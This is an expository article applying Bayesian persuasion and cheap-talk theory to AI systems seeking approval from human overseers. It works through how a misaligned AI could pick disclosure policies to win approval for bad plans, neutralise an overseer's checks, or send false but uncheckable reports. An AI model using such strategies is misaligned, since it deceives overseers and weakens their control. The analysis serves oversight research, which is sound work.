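# When human approval tells us something about an AI's values: Bayesian persuasion and signaling models

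## What an overseer's approval can reveal

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of economic theory that studies how one party, the sender, can influence another, the receiver, by choosing what evidence the receiver sees. The receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, gave the theory its standard form. Economists had already built models of signaling and strategic communication to study how informative a message can be when its sender has a stake in the response. Researchers have recently applied all these models to cases where the sender is an AI system and the receiver is a human.

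The human in these applications is an overseer, meaning a person or group (such as a review board) that approves or rejects the AI's proposals. For example, an AI might propose a change to a hospital's scheduling software. The AI has run the tests and read the code, but the overseer has done neither and decides based on a summary the AI wrote. Her approval may be strong evidence that the change will work, weak evidence, or no evidence at all, depending on how the AI chose what to include in the summary.

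Economists describe a sender by what it wants. For an AI, "wants" is shorthand for the outcomes its behaviour tends to favour. Similarly, *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) treats an AI's departures from its user's aims less as intentions than as dispositions that come from its training, data and settings.

### Prior, posterior and threshold

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's leading example, a judge believes that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. She earns 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. The prosecutor earns 1 whenever the judge convicts, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The same numbers apply when the overseer takes the judge's role and the AI takes the prosecutor's. Of the plans the AI proposes, 30% are good and 70% are bad. The overseer earns 1 for approving a good plan or rejecting a bad one, and the AI gains from every approval, whether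 the plan is good or bad.

The overseer's *prior* is the probability she gives to the plan being good before she hears from the AI, here 0.3. Her *posterior* is that probability after the AI's message. The *approval threshold* is the lowest posterior at which she approves. If her posterior is p, approving is right with probability p and rejecting is right with probability 1 − p, so she approves when p is above 0.5 and, by convention, when it equals 0.5. Other stakes would move the threshold. If a good plan gains g, a bad plan loses c and a rejected plan changes nothing, she approves when p is at least c/(g + c). If a bad plan loses nine times what a good one gains, the threshold is 0.9.

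If the AI sends nothing, the overseer's probability that a plan is good stays at 0.3, below the 0.5 she needs to approve it, so she rejects every plan and is right 70% of the time. If the AI reveals everything, she approves exactly the good plans, which are 30% of the total. An AI that gains from approval would want her to approve more than that. The rules under which it communicates determine how many more plans it can get approved and how informative her approval then is.

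### The likelihood ratio of approval

The likelihood ratio of approval measures what an approval is worth as evidence. It is the probability that the overseer approves when the plan is good, divided by the probability that she approves when the plan is bad. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds:

odds that the plan is good after approval = odds before approval × likelihood ratio

Suppose 30% of plans are good, and the AI's messages lead the overseer to approve 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. The 20% is her false approval rate, and the likelihood ratio is 80/20 = 4. Her approval raises the odds that a plan is good from 3:7 to 12:7, which is a probability of 12/19, or about 0.63. Out of 100 plans, she approves 24 of the 30 good ones and 14 of the 70 bad ones, so 24 of the 38 approved plans, or 63%, are good.

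Her rejections are also informative, since only 6 of the 62 plans she rejects are good, just under 10%. The two beliefs, weighted by how often each arises, average to the prior of 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only limit Bayes' rule places on a sender, so the AI can raise the overseer's belief in some cases only by lowering it in others.

| Good plans she approves | Bad plans she approves | Likelihood ratio | Share of approved plans that are good | Share of her decisions that are right |
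|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 30% | 50% |
| 70% | 30% | 2.33 | 50% | 70% |
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 63% | 80% |
| 100% | 0% | no upper limit | 100% | 100% |

Suppose an overseer starts with a 0.3 probability that a plan is good and approves it only if her posterior is at least 0.5. If she reasons correctly and knows how the AI selects its messages, at least half of the plans she approves will be good on average. A good plan must therefore be at least 7/3, or about 2.33, times as likely to be approved as a bad one. This minimum holds even if the AI has bad intentions.

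This depends on her knowing the AI's rule. Suppose she believes that the AI sends its favourable message for 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, but it actually sends that message for 38% of each. She approves 38 plans in 100, as often as she expects to, so her approval rate gives her no hint that anything is wrong. She thinks 63% of the plans she approves are good. The true figure is 30%, because the message is equally likely for good and bad plans (a likelihood ratio of 1).

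### Informative approval without benefit

An approval can be informative and still leave the overseer no better off. Suppose 30% of plans are good, and she approves 70% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Her approval then raises the probability that a plan is good from 0.3 to 0.5. But she judges 70% of plans correctly, the same as if she rejected every plan without reading it. Out of every 100 plans, she approves 21 good ones and 21 bad ones, so the gains and losses cancel.

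Yachbes and Tardos (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*. In their model the world is a list of yes-or-no facts. The human scores a point for each fact she guesses correctly, and the AI wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible. The AI sees the facts and follows whatever disclosure policy serves it best, and the human knows that policy. When the facts are independent, she scores exactly what she would have scored from her prior alone.

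An overseer can benefit when the facts she is guessing are correlated, because the AI has to influence all her guesses with one message and may fall short of its best possible result. Her gain is at most the AI's shortfall. Yachbes and Tardos prove that her score is at most 3/2 of what she would get from her prior alone, and they construct a case with six facts in which the ratio reaches 39/31, about 1.26. These results assume an ideal reasoner who knows the AI's policy, so an actual reviewer could do worse than she would with her prior alone.

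### The plan and the AI's values

So far we have used approval to judge whether a plan is good. People often want to use it to determine whether the AI's values are aligned, meaning that the AI pursues what the overseer wants. The arithmetic is the same, except that the ratio is now the probability that an aligned AI wins approval divided by the probability that a misaligned one does.

The two ratios can point in opposite directions. Suppose the overseer thinks the AI has a 50% chance of being aligned, and that 30% of its plans are good whether or not it is aligned. An aligned AI's messages lead her to approve 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, while a misaligned AI's messages lead her to approve 70% and 30%. She then approves 38% of the aligned AI's plans and 42% of the misaligned AI's. An approval raises the probability that the plan is good from 0.30 to about 0.56, but lowers the probability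 that the AI is aligned from 0.50 to 0.475. The numbers are invented, but a misaligned AI could plausibly win more approvals by pushing harder for them.

An approval can also carry no information about values. In an example from *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), a designer must decide which patients should get a risky treatment, knowing only that it helps 40% of them. The AI can see an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and the treatment helps everyone in the smaller group and nobody in the larger one. An aligned AI reports this. A misaligned AI reports that the treatment helps two thirds of the larger group and nobody in the smaller one. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the false report matches everything the designer can check, and the designer treats the larger group, none of whom benefit. The designer accepts either report, so acceptance doesn't distinguish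 the two AIs.

A good plan is sometimes a sign of good values, but an aligned AI can propose a bad plan by mistake, and a misaligned AI has a reason to propose good plans for as long as it needs approval. Overseers confuse whether a plan is good with whether the AI has good values because the first looks like evidence of the second.

### Three settings

*Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) describes the central puzzle of persuasion as why anyone would listen to a sender who they know is trying to change their mind. Its answers include common interest, verifiable information, costly signals and the sender's concern for its reputation. Economists study this problem in three classic settings.

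Under *commitment*, the sender binds itself in advance to a disclosure policy, which fixes the message it sends in each state of the world, and the receiver knows this policy. In *cheap talk*, messages are not binding, cannot be verified and do not directly affect the sender's payoff, so the receiver can rely on them only as far as the sender's interests overlap with hers. With *verifiable evidence*, the sender can withhold a message but cannot fake one.

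Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that costly signaling can separate honest from dishonest senders when the message is more burdensome for dishonest senders to send. This is hard to arrange for text, because an AI can write true and false statements with almost the same effort.

Hila ranks the three settings for human-AI communication from least to most trustworthy: cheap talk, verifiable disclosure and Bayesian persuasion. Bayesian persuasion's top place calls for caution because, although commitment to a policy fixes what each message means, the sender still chooses the policy. Garrido-Merchán argues that when training rewards an AI for securing one particular decision, and the AI can commit to a way of reporting, deliberately noisy reports serve it better than full honesty. Yachbes and Tardos's result for independent facts also supports this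 caution, since the human in their model knows the policy exactly and gains nothing from it.

### How the models reached AI

The connection to AI began informally, when an economist new to the field asked on LessWrong, a discussion site that many AI-safety researchers use, whether Bayesian persuasion could help model how people learn from an AI that may also manipulate them. The replies raised objections that still apply. One commenter pointed out that the expert in the model can only tell the truth and chooses which parts of it to reveal, whereas the harder problem with an AI is to get true statements at all. The same commenter noted that developers, unlike the model's receiver, choose the AI's reward, so they could penalise it for withholding information. Another doubted that a judge facing a capable AI would stick to Bayesian updating.

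In 2023, Condorelli and Furlan simulated cheap talk between two reinforcement learners, programs that learn from reward by trial and error. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis, by its own account the first, in which the sender is a simple learning algorithm and the receiver is a more sophisticated player. Fudenberg and Liang wrote in September 2025 that economic theory had "only recently started" to study misaligned AI. They cite a 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues on testing an AI without revealing which tasks are tests.

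*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina et al., 2025) extends the Bayesian persuasion model to conversations between one human and several AIs with different aims. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses the theory to measure how persuasive language models are.

By 2026 researchers disagreed about whether persuasion or cheap talk better describes a language model. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues for persuasion. Developers train most chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the outputs people rate highly, and the paper argues that this training shapes the model's text into a signal that moves readers' beliefs in the rewarded direction. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) argues for cheap talk, because a language model writes its advice after seeing the relevant facts and cannot commit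 to a signaling policy that outsiders have verified.

Commitment in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model requires that the sender settle on a disclosure rule in advance and that the receiver observe it. An AI whose developers have stopped training it meets the first condition, but few overseers can observe the rule it follows. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, traces commitment in practice to institutions. For example, a school's grading policy is public, and American law requires prosecutors to hand over evidence that favours the accused. Unless a developer, auditor or regulator plays a similar role for an AI's disclosure policy, cheap talk is a safer description of the overseer's situation than persuasion.

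## When the AI is bound to a disclosure policy the overseer knows

An overseer can rarely observe the rule by which an AI chooses its messages, but we start with the case where she can because it gives an upper limit on what the AI can gain in the others. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who commits to a known disclosure policy gains at least as much as the same sender would under any other rules of communication. If an AI that can commit gets at most 60% of its plans approved, the same AI would get at most 60% approved without commitment, provided the overseer reasons correctly and understands the rules.

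### The order of moves

Kamenica sets out the game in six steps. With the AI as sender, they are:

1. The AI chooses a disclosure policy, which fixes how likely each message is if the plan is good and how likely it is if the plan is bad.
2. The overseer observes which policy the AI chose.
3. Chance determines whether the plan is good. In the running example it is good with probability 0.3.
4. The policy produces a message.
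5. The overseer reads the message.
6. She approves or rejects the plan.

The AI makes its only choice at step 1, before it knows anything about the plan. It can't reword or withhold the message later, which is a strong assumption about a real AI. The overseer then updates her beliefs with Bayes' rule and makes whichever decision is better for her.

A policy can involve chance. For example, the AI might recommend every good plan and a random third of the bad ones. It could get the same effect by choosing tests that every good plan and a third of bad plans pass, then reporting the results honestly. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example similarly decides which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to question, and must report what he finds.

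The AI needs only two messages, "approve" and "reject". Suppose its policy uses five messages, three of which lead the overseer to approve. If the AI replaces those three with a single message, her belief after reading it is an average of three beliefs that were all high enough for approval, so she still approves.

### Beliefs that average to the prior

Each message leaves the overseer with a posterior. Before the message arrives, a policy therefore amounts to a spread of possible posteriors, each with its own probability. Kamenica and Gentzkow call the spread *Bayes plausible* if it averages to the prior, which is the one limit that Bayes' rule places on a sender. For any such spread, a simple formula gives a policy that produces it:

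probability of the message in a given state = (posterior probability of that state after the message × overall probability of the message) ÷ prior probability of that state

The AI can therefore choose the distribution of the overseer's beliefs directly. In the running example, the best distribution for the AI averages to 0.3 and puts as much probability as possible on beliefs of 0.5 or more, where the overseer approves.

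### Finding the best policy on a graph

We can draw a graph with the overseer's belief that the plan is good on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and the AI's payoff on the vertical axis. The AI earns 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, so the graph is a single step, with a height of 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. If the AI stays silent, the belief stays at the prior of 0.3 and the AI earns 0.

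A policy with two messages gives two points on this graph, one for each posterior. The height at 0.3 of the straight line between them is the AI's average payoff, because the weights that average the two beliefs to 0.3 also average the two payoffs. Full disclosure produces beliefs of 0 and 1, and the line between those points has a height of 0.3 at the prior. The line from a belief of 0 to the edge of the step at 0.5 is steeper and has a height of 0.6 at the prior, the highest of any line between two points on the graph.

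Repeating this for every prior traces out the *concave envelope*, the lowest curve that lies on or above the graph and whose slope never increases. It looks like a string pulled tight over the graph. Here the envelope rises in a straight line to a height of 1 at a belief of 0.5, then stays flat. The AI can gain by choosing its messages at any prior where the envelope lies above the graph, which in this example means any prior above 0 and below 0.5.

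Kamenica traces the method to the Cold War. From 1966 to 1968, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency retained a group of economists that included Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. The group worried, among other things, that American negotiators might reveal facts about the US arsenal by how they negotiated. Aumann and Maschler developed the method to solve that problem, and for decades economists used it mainly to study repeated games.

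### The running example solved

The best line joins beliefs of 0 and 0.5. Since 0.3 = 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5, the AI sends "reject" 40% of the time and "approve" 60%. By the formula above, it sends "approve" with probability 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 1 if the plan is good, and 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 3/7 if the plan is bad.

Out of 100 plans, the AI recommends all 30 good ones and 30 of the 70 bad ones. The overseer approves all 60, and half of them are good. She approves them knowing that only 30% of plans are good and that the AI designed its policy to win as many approvals as possible.

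Two features of this policy hold for optimal policies more widely. First, when the overseer rejects a plan, she is certain that it is bad. If she were rejecting some good plans, the AI could recommend those too, which would win more approvals and make its recommendations more convincing. Second, when she approves a plan, she is indifferent between approving and rejecting it. If she strictly preferred to approve, the AI could recommend a few more bad plans and still win her approval.

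The result assumes that an indifferent overseer approves, but this convention hardly matters in the example. If she rejected at exactly 0.5, the AI could recommend 29 bad plans instead of 30. Her posterior would be 30/59, or about 0.51, so she would approve 59 plans in 100, and the AI could get as close to 60 as it liked. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows that the convention is harmless when every action the receiver might take is her single best action at some belief, which is usually true when she has finitely many actions.

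They also construct a case where the convention matters. The judge can convict with either of two sentences that she considers equally good, but the prosecutor finds one of them worse than an acquittal. With a prior of 0.25, the standard policy earns the prosecutor 0.5 on average if the judge always picks the sentence he prefers. If she always picks the other, it earns him −0.5, and he does best by giving her no information. An AI could face the same problem if its overseer had two forms of approval that she considered equally good but the AI valued very differently.

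### Formulas for any prior and threshold

Let p be the overseer's prior and t her approval threshold, with p below t. The AI recommends every good plan and a share x of the bad ones. Her posterior after a recommendation is p/(p + (1 − p)x), and the AI raises x until this falls to t. Solving for x gives the false approval rate, and the other two quantities follow:

- false approval rate: x = p(1 − t) / (t(1 − p))
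- overall approval rate: p + (1 − p)x = p/t
- likelihood ratio of approval: 1/x = t(1 − p) / (p(1 − t))

The overseer approves every good plan, so the likelihood ratio is the inverse of the false approval rate. It also equals the odds at the threshold divided by the odds at the prior. With p = 0.3 and t = 0.5, those odds are 1:1 and 3:7, so the ratio is 7/3.

Now suppose that a bad plan would cost the overseer nine times what a good one would gain her, so that her threshold is 0.9. The AI can get only a third of its plans approved. It recommends all the good plans and 1 bad plan in 21, and an approval multiplies the odds that a plan is good by 21. For a prior of 0.3 the formulas give:

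| Approval threshold | Plans she approves | Bad plans she approves | Likelihood ratio of approval | Share of approved plans that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 42.9% | 2.33 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 14.3% | 7 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 33.3% | 4.8% | 21 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 30.3% | 0.4% | 231 | 99% |

How much the overseer's approval reveals about a plan depends on her own standard, because a committed AI supplies just enough evidence to meet it.

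### Why no sender can beat p/t

An approval rate of p/t is the highest any sender can achieve with an overseer who reasons correctly and knows the policy. To prove this, let A be the probability that she approves a plan.

1. She approves only when her posterior is at least t. Her posteriors are accurate, so at least a share t of the plans she approves are good.
2. The probability that a plan is both good and approved is therefore at least t × A.
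3. That probability can't exceed p, the probability that a plan is good in the first place. So t × A is at most p, and A is at most p/t.

Yachbes and Tardos prove the version for a threshold of 0.5, where the cap is 2p. The argument doesn't depend on the sender's ability, so an AI that writes better, runs more tests or models the overseer perfectly faces the same cap as a simple one. The overseer's intelligence matters only in that she must calculate a correct posterior. But the cap holds only if she is right about the policy. An AI that she wrongly trusts could win approval for every plan.

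The cap applies to each option separately, so an AI with several options to offer can do better. Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, study a receiver who chooses between a safe default and several risky options and takes a risky option only if she is sure enough that it is the right one. They show that when the most likely options have a large enough combined prior probability, the sender can always steer her away from the default.

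For example, suppose a hospital is considering two new scheduling systems. The overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that system A is the right choice, a 25% chance that system B is, and a 45% chance that the hospital should keep its current system. She will adopt a system only if she is at least 50% sure that it is the right one. By the p/t rule, the AI can get A adopted at most 60% of the time and B at most 50% of the time. These add up to more than 100%, so the AI can get one of the two adopted in every case. Out of 100 cases, it recommends A in the 30 where A is right and in 25 of the 45 where neither is. It recommends B in the 25 where B is right and in the remaining 20 where neither is. The overseer is then about 55% sure of whichever system the AI recommends, so she adopts one all 100 times, although in 45 of those cases the hospital should have kept its current system.

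### Informative approval that gains the overseer nothing

In the running example, the AI's policy gets 60 of every 100 plans approved, compared with 30 under full disclosure. The overseer approves 30 good plans and 30 bad ones, and rejects the other 40 bad ones. She is right 70% of the time, the same as if she rejected every plan without reading it.

The higher threshold makes her approval far more informative, but it doesn't help her. If 90 of 300 plans are good and her threshold is 0.9, she approves the 90 good plans and 10 bad ones. If she gains 1 from each good plan and loses 9 from each bad one, her gains and losses are both 90. The same happens at any threshold, because the probability that an approved plan is good exactly equals the threshold, where by definition approving is worth no more to her than rejecting, and she would have rejected the other plans anyway.

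Yachbes and Tardos prove a trade-off between the overseer's payoff and the AI's when the threshold is 0.5. For each plan, the overseer gets a point if she decides correctly and the AI gets a point if she approves. Together they can earn two points on a good plan but only one on a bad plan, since the overseer is wrong if she approves it and the AI gets nothing if she rejects it. Their combined average is therefore at most 1 + p, or 1.3 in the running example. Full disclosure gives the overseer 1 and the AI 0.3. The AI's best policy gives the overseer 0.7 and the AI 0.6, because every approval beyond the good plans is a mistake by the overseer.

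Yachbes and Tardos showed that the overseer can gain when an AI reports on many related facts at once, but they proved that this gain is small when the facts are only weakly related. Suppose every combination of facts is at least 90% as likely as it would be if the facts were independent. Then she can gain at most 0.1 correct guesses per fact.

The overseer at least can't lose, because a receiver can always ignore the message and do what she would have done without it. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) gives this standard argument and proves the same guarantee for its own model, where the receiver has a fixed bias in how she updates her beliefs. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, limited rationality may be the cause.

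The overseer might try to protect herself by checking plans on her own. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a judge who sees the favourable message would benefit from even a little extra information, because she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Suppose the overseer has a check that catches one bad plan in five and never flags a good one. Out of every 100 plans, the AI recommends 30 bad ones. If the AI doesn't expect the check, she catches 6 of those 30 and makes the right decision on 76 of the 100.

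If the AI knows about the check when it chooses its policy, it can cancel the benefit. Suppose 60 of 200 plans are good. The AI now recommends 75 bad plans along with the good ones, instead of 60. The check catches 15 of the bad plans, so the overseer approves 60 good plans and 60 bad ones, and she is again right 70% of the time. The check helps her against an AI that has prepared for it only if it catches more than four in seven bad plans, because then fewer than 60 would get through even if the AI recommended all 140. Kamenica describes a related result by Matyskova (2018), who lets the receiver buy more information after the sender's message. The threat of buying it never helps the sender, but it can leave the receiver either better or worse off.

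The overseer does better if she commits in advance to a stricter approval rule. Suppose her stakes justify a threshold of 0.5 but she commits to approving only when her posterior is at least 0.9, and the AI knows this before it chooses its policy. The AI then recommends 90 good plans and 10 bad ones out of every 300, and she is right 97% of the time instead of 70%. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a receiver who can fully commit could go further and take the sender's least preferred action whenever she has any doubt, which would force full disclosure. The commitment is hard to keep because a plan that is 60% likely to be good is still worth approving when she has to decide on it, so she needs a written rule or an outside body that stops her from making exceptions.

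### When the AI discloses everything or nothing

In the running example, the AI blends good and bad plans because its payoff jumps at a single belief. With other payoffs, its best policy depends on the shape of the graph of its payoff against the overseer's belief. If the graph curves upward (is convex), a straight line between any two points on it lies above it, so the AI gains by spreading the overseer's beliefs as far apart as possible, which it does by disclosing everything. If the graph curves downward (is concave), such lines lie below it, and the AI does best by disclosing nothing. If the graph is a straight line, all policies are worth the same to the AI.

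Suppose the overseer gives the AI a share of a computing budget equal to her belief that its project is good. Her prior is 0.3, so a silent AI gets 30% of the budget. With full disclosure, it gets the whole budget 30% of the time and nothing otherwise.

- If the project needs most of the budget to achieve anything, the AI's payoff might be the square of its share. Silence is then worth 0.09 and full disclosure 0.3, so it discloses everything.
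- If the first part of the budget does most of the work, the payoff might be the square root of the share. Silence is then worth about 0.55 and full disclosure 0.3, so it stays silent.
- If the payoff is simply the share, both are worth 0.3.

The overseer follows the same rule in all three cases. Whether she learns everything or nothing depends only on how the AI values larger and smaller budgets.

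A step function is neither convex nor concave, and Kamenica and Gentzkow give a simpler test for such cases. A sender can gain if some belief would lead the receiver to act more to the sender's liking and a small change in her current belief wouldn't change what she does. An overseer with a prior of 0.3 rejects the plan, and she would also reject it at 0.2 or 0. Bad news therefore doesn't hurt the AI, and the AI can report bad news about some plans to make its good news about others more credible.

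When the receiver has a fixed, finite list of options, a small change in belief almost never changes her choice, so the sender can usually gain from persuasion. This gain can shrink to almost nothing as the number of options grows. An AI therefore has more room to persuade an overseer who can only approve or reject than one who can choose among many degrees of approval.

### Partly shared interests

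An AI might care whether a plan is good and still want approval for its own sake. Suppose it gains 1 from every approval but loses d if the approved plan turns out to be bad. If d is 0.9, the AI still gains 0.1 when a bad plan is approved, so it recommends as many bad plans as it can without losing the overseer's approval, which is again 3 in 7. An AI with no concern for quality would follow the same policy. Once d exceeds 1, the AI recommends only good plans. The likelihood ratio of approval is therefore 7/3 for every d below 1 and infinite for every d above 1.

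Partial concern for quality does help when the overseer can approve only a limited number of plans. Suppose d is 0.5 and she can approve at most 40 plans in 100. The AI gets the 30 good plans approved first, because it values them more, and then only 10 bad ones. She is right 90% of the time. With a limit of 30 she would be right every time, and with a lower limit she would have to reject some good plans. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (2021) proves a related result for two states and two actions. Among limits that meet the paper's feasibility condition, a tighter one never leaves the receiver worse off under the sender's best policy. With more than two states, a tighter limit can hurt the receiver.

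Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example shows a similar switch when the decision is a matter of degree. In a version adapted to an AI, an overseer must decide what share of a hospital's scheduling to automate, and she chooses the share she expects to be right. The AI's preferred share is α × (the right share) + (1 − α) × (a fixed target). The target is above 100%, and α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how closely the AI's preference follows the right share. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the actual share and the share they want. The AI's expected payoff is then a constant plus (2α − 1) times the expected square of the overseer's estimate, so the AI discloses everything if α is above one half and nothing if α is below.

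Suppose the right share is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, and the fixed target is 1.2. If α is 0.75, the AI's ideal share is 0.45 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. Its average loss is about 0.036 if it reveals the truth and 0.081 if it stays silent and the overseer chooses 0.5. If α is 0.25, its ideal share is 0.95 or 1.1, and its average loss is about 0.326 if it reveals the truth and 0.281 if it stays silent.

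Moving the target from 1.2 to 5 would make the AI much unhappier with every outcome but wouldn't change its policy, because a constant preference for more automation adds the same expected loss whatever the AI reveals. So an AI can disagree sharply with its overseer about how much to automate and still tell her everything it knows, as long as its preferred level of automation rises and falls enough with hers.

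Closer interests can also reduce the information the overseer receives. An AI that gains from every approval is closer in its preferences to an overseer with a threshold of 0.5 than to one with a threshold of 0.9, because the overseer with the lower threshold agrees with it over a wider range of beliefs. The AI also needs less evidence to persuade her, so the likelihood ratio of her approval is 2.33 instead of 21. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that closer alignment always makes the sender better off but can either increase or decrease how much the sender reveals. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) identifies when closer interests make the sender's payoff more convex, in a loose sense, for cases where the receiver acts on her average estimate.

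An overseer might also limit what the AI can find out. This can't help her if the AI gains equally from every approval, because it would mix bad plans in with whatever good ones it could identify until she was back at her threshold. *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion* studies decisions between two actions and finds that, when such a limit does help the receiver, the best one lets the sender learn only what she would disclose if she were the one persuading the sender. The overseer can use this limit only if the AI itself would prefer a rejection when the evidence is bad enough.

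## When the AI can say anything at no cost

An AI that commits to its policy can win approval for 60 plans in 100, but the policy fails if nothing holds the AI to it. Under that policy, the AI sends "reject" for 40 of the bad plans. For any of these, it could send "approve" instead, without penalty, and win another approval. An AI that gains from every approval would therefore recommend all 100 plans. An overseer who understands this learns nothing from a recommendation, so her belief that a plan is good stays at 0.3 and she rejects everything.

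In a cheap talk game, the AI chooses its message only after observing the state. In an *equilibrium*, neither side could do better by changing its own strategy, and the overseer's beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from the AI's strategy. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* that one equilibrium, called *babbling*, always exists. In it, the AI's messages have no connection to the state, so the overseer does best to ignore them, and because she ignores them, the AI loses nothing by sending them at random. The overseer can learn about the state from the AI's messages only if a more informative equilibrium also exists.

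### When the AI wants a little more than the overseer

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) answered this for a sender whose interests partly match the receiver's. In our example, the overseer must again decide how much of a hospital's scheduling to automate, but now the right share is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and only the AI knows it. The overseer wants to automate exactly the right share, and the AI wants the right share plus a fixed bias, b. Losses are squared distances, as before.

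Exact reports can't survive here. If b is 0.05 and the overseer believes whatever number she reads, the AI reports 0.45 when the right share is 0.40. If she subtracts 0.05 from every report, the AI gains by adding 0.10. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the AI in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains the number. Four steps give the intervals:

1. The overseer automates the midpoint of whichever interval the AI names, because that is her best estimate.
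2. When the number lies exactly on the cut between two intervals, the AI must be indifferent between naming one and naming the other. Otherwise it would misreport numbers close to the cut. Its preferred share, the cut plus b, is therefore halfway between the two midpoints.
3. If the interval below the cut has length L and the one above has length M, the point halfway between their midpoints is (M − L)/4 above the cut. Setting this equal to b gives M = L + 4b, so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b.
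4. With N intervals, the lengths add up to N times the first length plus 2N(N − 1)b. They must add up to 1, so the first interval has a positive length only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

For b = 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 with three intervals and 1.2 with four, so the AI can use at most three. Their lengths are 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15, with cuts at 2/15 (about 0.13) and 7/15 (about 0.47). The overseer automates about 0.07 of the scheduling after "low", 0.30 after "middle" and 0.73 after "high".

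The AI doesn't exaggerate because the top interval is so wide. If the right share is 0.45, the AI would like 0.50. Sending "middle" leads to 0.30, which is 0.20 lower than the AI wants, and sending "high" leads to 0.73, which is 0.23 higher, so the AI truthfully sends "middle". If b is 0.25 or more, even two intervals are impossible and only babbling remains.

The overseer's average loss is 0.083 if the AI babbles and 0.016 if its messages distinguish three intervals, a reduction of about four fifths. The AI's average loss with three intervals is 0.018, but it would be only 0.0025 if the overseer knew the exact number. An AI that could commit in advance to a reporting rule would disclose everything, so its inability to commit leaves both sides worse off here.

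When b is 0.05, there is also a babbling equilibrium and a two-interval equilibrium with a cut at 0.4. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that before the AI learns the number, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. They also show that the receiver does better in that equilibrium as the two sides' preferences become more similar. This is more reassuring than the result for a committed sender, who may reveal less as its interests approach the receiver's.

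### When the AI wants approval whatever the facts

An AI that gains equally from every approval doesn't want a different decision for a good plan than for a bad one. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, study senders of this type, such as salespeople on commission and politicians who want to win an election. Their central condition is that every message the sender uses must earn it the same payoff. For a yes/no decision, this leaves the overseer's approval with no value as evidence. In the running example:

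1. Each message gives the AI some chance of approval, and that chance is the AI's whole payoff whether the plan is good or bad. The AI therefore uses only the messages with the highest chance, which means that every message in use has the same chance of approval.
2. The overseer's beliefs after the messages in use average to her prior of 0.3. At least one of these messages must leave her at 0.3 or lower, and after reading it she rejects the plan for certain.
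3. The chance of approval after that message is zero, so it is zero after every message in use. She never approves.

If her prior is 0.7 instead, at least one message leaves her at 0.7 or higher and she approves for certain, so she must approve after every message. The AI's messages could still move her belief between, say, 0.6 and 0.9, but they would never change her decision. She can approve some plans and reject others only if her prior is exactly 0.5. Every message must then leave her at 0.5, and she approves at random, regardless of the plan. In all these cases a good plan is as likely to be approved as a bad one, so if she ever approves, the likelihood ratio is 1.

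Commitment is therefore worth 60 approvals in 100 to the AI in the running example, and nothing to the overseer.

The AI's concern for quality doesn't help unless it is strong enough to make the AI want bad plans rejected. Suppose again that the AI gains 1 from each approval but loses d if the approved plan is bad. If d is below 1, it still prefers more approval for every plan, so the same proof applies. If d is above 1, it wants exactly the good plans approved, and an equilibrium exists in which it tells the truth and she believes it.

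Lipnowski and Ravid also show this result on a graph of the AI's payoff against the overseer's belief. A committed AI can join any two points on the graph with a straight line. Without commitment, it can join only points of equal height, because otherwise it would always send the message that leads to the higher point. At a belief of 0.3 the graph has a height of 0, and no horizontal line between higher points passes above it, so an AI without commitment can't get more than 0 there.

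If an overseer approves some of an AI's plans and rejects others purely because of its summaries, at least one assumption of the model has failed. Perhaps the AI's interests depend on whether the plan is good, or lying has a downside for the AI or is easy to catch. More worryingly, she may have misjudged how the AI chooses its words.

The same reasoning applies to messages about the sender's character. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models two sides that distrust each other and finds that costless reassurance carries no information, because every type of sender wants the other side to cooperate. If a message costs some types slightly more than others, it becomes partly informative.

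### More than two options

An AI that prefers one of several options can win some trust by making its recommendation of that option less convincing. In Lipnowski and Ravid's leading example, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or do nothing. Exactly one reform is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker passes a reform only if the probability that it is good is at least 3/4. The think tank gains 2 from reform 2, 1 from reform 1 and 0 if the lawmaker does nothing.

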